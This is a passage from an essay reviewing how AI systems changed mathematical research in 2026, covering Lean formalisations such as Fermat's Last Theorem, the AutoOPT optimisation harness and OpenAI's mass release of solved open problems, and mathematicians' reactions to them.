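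Lean's limits eased quickly. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and people contributed only occasional high-level instructions. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of which theorems depended on which.

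The Fermat proof meets each of the cautions that Ryu and his co-authors published that month. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which also rules out the trick that Trail of Bits used. A comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof also contains no placeholders.

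The history of the theorem supports Ryu's account of refereeing. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published in 1995. Claude's formalisation is strong evidence about speed but weak evidence about finding errors, because by 2026 nobody doubted the result and Claude followed a simplified account of the proof that other mathematicians had written. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the feat but a lot about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

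The classification of finite simple groups is more informative about errors. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry, and its proof is spread over a huge literature that no single person had fully understood. The start-up Axiom Math had AI formalise it in autumn 2026 and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. That is about two per paper, which fits Ryu's remark about minor mistakes. It doesn't support his remark about major ones, but it isn't a fair test of that remark, because many specialists had worked on these papers for decades, giving them much more scrutiny than an ordinary paper with five readers.

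Ryu's imagined 300-page proof closely resembles Harald Helfgott's work on the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, found problems in it and repaired them in a text that grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had been formally verified by 10 November 2026, thirteen years after the announcement. By then Anthropic could repeat the Fermat formalisation in 30 hours.

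So Ryu was right that AI would shorten the checking of long proofs, and it happened within months. But in April he had described the language model itself judging whether a proof was correct. In these cases, the model translated the proofs into Lean, which checked whether each step was valid. The translation can still go wrong. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, and the result was full of errors. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs, so human readers and models acting as reviewers have to check the rest.

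### Whether the checker must be an expert

On the podcast, Bubeck said that expertise was more valuable than ever. He pointed to people without mathematical training who had used AI to write proofs that were tens of pages long and wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* attributes the warning to both guests, and the warning is consistent with what Ryu told OpenAI in 2025.

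That same month, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with no advanced training in mathematics, got a correct solution from GPT-5.4 Pro to a problem that Erdős had posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Each set has a score, the sum of $1/(n\log n)$ over its members, and Erdős guessed that the highest possible score approaches 1 as all the numbers in the set become large. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck. Price knew none of this history. He told Scientific American that the model had produced "what looked like a right solution" to a single prompt.

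Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists. As mentioned earlier, it used a formula from related areas and was so poorly written that specialists had to decipher it. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it to bring out the main idea.

Castelvecchi reports that Price and Barreto feed each proposed proof back to ChatGPT, have it look for errors and make it try again until it finds none. This resembles Ryu's first stage without the second. For this problem, Lean took the place of the second stage. Barreto used software from the company Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean and certify it automatically. In the spring of 2026, most proofs could not be translated this way.

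The case counts against the view that only someone fluent in a subject can get a valid new result from a model. It better supports the narrower claim that specialists are needed to see why a proof works and whether the idea is useful elsewhere. We can't infer from it how often amateurs succeed, because Price's failed attempts are not on record.

Ryu's remedy of staking one's reputation is weaker here too, since an amateur has little standing in the field to lose. The burden of a wrong proof falls mainly on whoever has to read it. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI can produce convincing arguments whose mistakes take a long time to find, and that journal editors already have "horror stories". A journal could shift some of that burden back to authors by asking for a Lean proof with the paper. Referees would still have to check that the formal statement is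 the right one and decide whether the result is interesting, but they would no longer have to search every line for an error. Producing a Lean proof is becoming affordable. Anthropic's researchers formalised another well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days, using three personal subscriptions.

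## What Ryu leaves to human mathematicians, and what he predicts

Even if Lean checks every line of a proof, someone has to decide what is worth proving. In 2025 Ryu treated this kind of judgement as the mathematician's job. He told OpenAI that mathematicians have a sense of whether a colleague's rough idea will work, and he thought people and AI could combine especially well here. He had relied on similar intuition to guess that the NAG problem might have a short proof and to decide when to drop an approach.

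The problem was a good choice, since the new part of the proof takes up only about a page, according to OpenAI Academy. The second version of the paper contains another example of people supplying the question. In it, Jang and Ryu conjectured that the integrals earlier researchers had relied on can be infinite, and an internal OpenAI model later proved this for Ryu's infinite-path paper.

### How AutoOPT divides the work

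In August 2026 Kim and colleagues built a similar division of labour into AutoOPT. They call it a domain-specific harness, meaning a set of tools, prompts and checks that experts build around a general-purpose model so that it can use the specialised methods of their field. AutoOPT designs first-order methods, algorithms that, like NAG, use only gradients. The task is always to find the step sizes that give the best worst-case guarantee for a given class of functions and number of steps. A researcher works through four stages by talking to an AI agent.

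| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Numerical design | Class of functions, number of steps, quantity to make small, starting condition | Step sizes and a numerical certificate of the guarantee | The mathematics, before the agent writes code; then the code and its results |
| 2. Finding a formula | The numbers and derivation from stage 1 | A candidate formula and candidate proofs | The material, before it goes to the model; then the candidates |
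| 3. Formal verification | The candidate theorems and proofs | Lean proofs | The match between the formal statements and the paper's |
| 4. Interpretation | The verified theorems | A paper | People do this stage themselves |

The first stage has to find a worst case among infinitely many functions. A method that takes $N$ steps involves only $N+2$ points, $x_0,\dots,x_N$ and a minimiser, so only the function's values and gradients at those points matter. For smooth convex functions, one inequality, applied to every pair of points, captures everything that smoothness and convexity imply about these values and gradients. Specialists had used the same inequality for the step-size problem in August 2025. AutoOPT searches for weights with which these inequalities add up to a bound, while adjusting the step sizes to make the bound as small as possible. This produces an algorithm and a numerical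 proof of its guarantee. The computer combines the inequalities, but experts chose them when they built the harness, and Ryu had considered choosing them the more creative job.

The paper's main example is a method for making the gradient small at the last point. The gradient is zero at a minimiser, and a user can measure it without knowing the minimum value. AutoOPT solved the design problem for every number of steps $N$ from 1 to 25. The best step size for one step is $1.4142/L$, which is easy to recognise as $\sqrt2/L$, but for 25 steps there are 325 numbers to explain.

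From these numbers the model found a description that works for every $N$. It uses a sequence that falls from $\rho_0=1$ to $\rho_{N+1}=0$ and satisfies

$$\Omega_N(\rho_k-\rho_{k+1})^2=\rho_k(1-\rho_{k+1}^2),\qquad k=0,\dots,N.$$

Only one value of the constant $\Omega_N$ makes the sequence end at zero. For $N=1$ this value is $1+\sqrt2$, which again gives a step size of $\sqrt2/L$. The model then rewrote the method to carry forward a few vectors, as NAG does, instead of a table of step sizes. It also turned the weights into a proof with an energy function.

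If the starting point is at distance $R$ from a minimiser, the theorem gives

$$\|\nabla f(x_N)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{L^2R^2}{\Omega_N^2}\ \le\ \frac{\varpi^4L^2R^2}{(N+1)^4}.$$

Here $\varpi\approx2.622$ is the lemniscate constant. A lemniscate is a curve shaped like a figure eight, and $\varpi$ is the ratio of its perimeter to its diameter, as $\pi$ is for a circle. It appears because, when $N$ is large, each $\rho_k$ differs little from the next, and the recurrence behaves like the differential equation $\sqrt{\Omega_N}\,d\rho/dk=-\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho^2)}$. Falling from 1 to 0 then takes about

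$$\sqrt{\Omega_N}\int_0^1\frac{d\rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho^2)}}=\varpi\sqrt{\Omega_N}$$

steps. Setting this equal to $N+1$ gives $\Omega_N\approx(N+1)^2/\varpi^2$.

For $N=9$ the simpler bound is $47.27\,L^2R^2/10^4$, or about $0.0047\,L^2R^2$. The squared gradient can be as large as $L^2R^2$ at the start, so nine steps reduce the worst case by a factor of more than 200. The simpler bound is loose for small $N$, and solving the recurrence gives $\Omega_9\approx25.6$ and a tighter guarantee of about $0.0015\,L^2R^2$. For large $N$, the new guarantee is about 1.35 times better than the previous best, which came from running one algorithm for the first half of the steps and another for the second.

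The Lean project has 7,384 lines and proves ten theorems, including this bound for every $N$. It does not prove that the method is the best possible fixed-step method. AutoOPT certified this numerically for 1 to 5 steps. For 6 to 25 steps, it established only local optimality, meaning that no small change to the solution improves it.

Kim and colleagues ran AutoOPT from a laptop, using publicly available models and a ChatGPT subscription costing $200 a month. AutoOPT doesn't handle stochastic methods, which use randomly sampled gradients, or second-order methods, which also use curvature. They say it automates research to a degree that models alone can't yet match, but they report no run of the same models without AutoOPT's harness. They also cite recent work in their field that used a simpler setup, including a case where GPT-5.6 Sol Pro closed a gap that had been open since 1996 in optimisation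 without derivatives. In that case a person gave the model a known question, whereas AutoOPT had to produce the algorithm as well as the theorem.

### Which results deserve a paper

Kim and colleagues argue that proofs of new results are no longer scarce, so authors should publish a new and correct result only if it is interesting enough to other researchers. They also want authors to extract an insight that readers can use elsewhere. A table of 325 step sizes with a Lean proof would be correct, but it would teach people little about designing algorithms, especially if its authors had no intuition for why it worked.

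Their own paper leaves out some proofs for this reason or a similar one. It makes two further observations, one about a continuous-time version of its second algorithm and one about a symmetry of both algorithms, without detailed proofs or Lean checks. Readers who want the proofs or checks can run AutoOPT. This saves effort, but until somebody runs it, readers have less assurance about these observations than about the main theorems.

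The call for restraint is hard to reconcile with what Ryu said on the OpenAI Podcast in April 2026. He was more confident than before that a very specialised result would eventually be used, because AI would have read it even if hardly anyone else had. That is a reason to publish more. The two views are consistent only if a future model could easily prove an unpublished result again when someone needed it. Withholding a result that took a lot of computing or luck to find could be a real loss.

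The paper ends by calling three parts of research "irreducibly human": choosing the problems, interpreting the answers and conveying the insight to others. It gives no argument that models could never do them. AutoOPT leaves these parts to people by design, so its success can't show that people are necessary for them. But in April Ryu had said that language models could come up with good questions and that people did not yet appreciate this. He suggested that people tell ChatGPT which mathematics they know and ask it for an open question at that level. He may distinguish between posing a question and deciding that people should care about the answer, but the paper doesn't.

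### His forecasts and the results of 2026

In October 2025 Ryu expected language models and Lean to become mainstream in mathematics. He compared this to chess, where engines have been stronger than people for years, but people still play and use engines to train. The analogy is weak because a game is worth playing even if a computer would play it better, whereas a theorem is open only until someone proves it.

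The forecast about tools has held up well. By February 2026 OpenAI counted more than a million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced topics in science and mathematics. In November Quanta Magazine reported that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics. Neither source gives the share of research mathematicians who use Lean.

Jang and Ryu made a bolder forecast in the second version of their paper, where they said they believed models would come to help people with problems whose solutions, unlike the NAG proof, are "difficult even in hindsight". They gave no date, but the forecast came true in less than a year. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results on long-standing problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. The Navier–Stokes solution and more than 100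 other results followed by 21 September, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers at once, by the count in The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted problems rather than papers. They found that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 372. It claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of those 372, about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of all those it tried. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

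Jang and Ryu were therefore right about the difficulty, but they had written about models assisting people. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to the company's account in Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the least total weight. Scott Aaronson reported in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, by their account, GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual intervention from them. Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify. They describe nothing like the steering Ryu had done a year earlier.

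The October release also makes it less valuable to judge which problems are likely to have short proofs, as Ryu did in 2025. His attempt on NAG took him several evenings, so the choice of problem mattered. The average October result used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, a company can try all 4,000 problems for at most a few million dollars. It doesn't need to guess in advance which ones can be solved, though someone still has to decide which solutions deserve attention.

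Another forecast from the April podcast is probably Ryu's, although the transcript does not label the speakers. The speaker said an ordinary chat could hold about 50 pages of mathematics, too little for the deepest results. He expected models to get past this limit as coding agents do, by keeping notes and summarising long sessions. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At a thousand tokens a page, even the lower figure is 1,000 pages. So models did start to think at much greater length, though for hours rather than the months that people need.

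Some direct evidence supports Ryu's prediction that mathematics will become more connected. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from Roman Sauer, who found a favourite trick of his, along with two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour.

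There is less evidence that models pose good questions. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that Claude's work related to the Riemann hypothesis showed AI doing interesting research and not only solving the problems people give it. Bubeck claimed on the podcast that people had considered writing papers on questions from OpenAI's models, but he gave no examples. He also went further than Ryu, predicting that within a year or two models could do more or less everything human researchers do. He wanted people to keep choosing the problems that matter, because an AI does not suffer from the diseases it might help cure.

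### Tests of research judgement

Two studies from 2026 tested models' judgement more directly, but on AI research rather than mathematics. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. The model got about 55 pairs right, and guessing would get about 46, give or take five, so it was probably slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

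Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

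The difference may come from feedback. In TasteVal the model could run an experiment, see that an idea had failed and try another. In TASTE it had to match experts' opinions without trying anything, and the experts themselves often disagreed. If this explanation is right and carries over to mathematics, AI is more likely to take over judging which approach is promising and when to drop it than judging which theorems are worth proving, because a model can attempt a proof and have Lean check it, but no such check exists for a theorem's worth. That would support Ryu's August list, which keeps the choice of problems but no longer mentions the choice of approach. This is still a guess, because nobody has run comparable tests on mathematicians.

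### Objections to the pace

Many mathematicians admired the October results but disliked how they arrived. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of his field on the list, and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. His larger objection was that open problems are a resource mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries. They give the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and OpenAI had used up hundreds of them in a day, a loss that the comparison with chess leaves out.

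Wilton also complained that the papers named no authors, that OpenAI had not submitted them to journals, and that it had not explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. The last complaint was only partly fair, since OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems it tried. But Leech and colleagues say it released prompts for only ten of the results.

OpenAI had invited about 40 mathematicians to discuss the future of research and teaching, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August, and it drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study when planning the release. It also promised to write future papers better and to fund workshops on the major results. By the AutoOPT paper's standards, the results were interesting but poorly explained. Ryu and his co-authors wanted authors to find the insight before publishing,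 but OpenAI left much of that work to readers.

The objection closest to Ryu's own worries is about training. On the podcast he said that people his age had learned to code by struggling with a debugger, that university students no longer have to, and that this was "very dangerous". The Decoder also attributes the remark to him. Bubeck feared that mathematicians would ask ChatGPT for simple explanations and end up understanding less. After the October release, Henry Bradford worried that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Some established mathematicians had already left universities for AI companies, as Quanta Magazine reported in April.

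In April, Ryu said that mathematics would be more fun because solutions would come faster and people could move on to harder problems. He said this before a model solved hundreds of hard problems in one release. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the autumn's results, and the AutoOPT paper from August is his latest known statement on what mathematicians should do.
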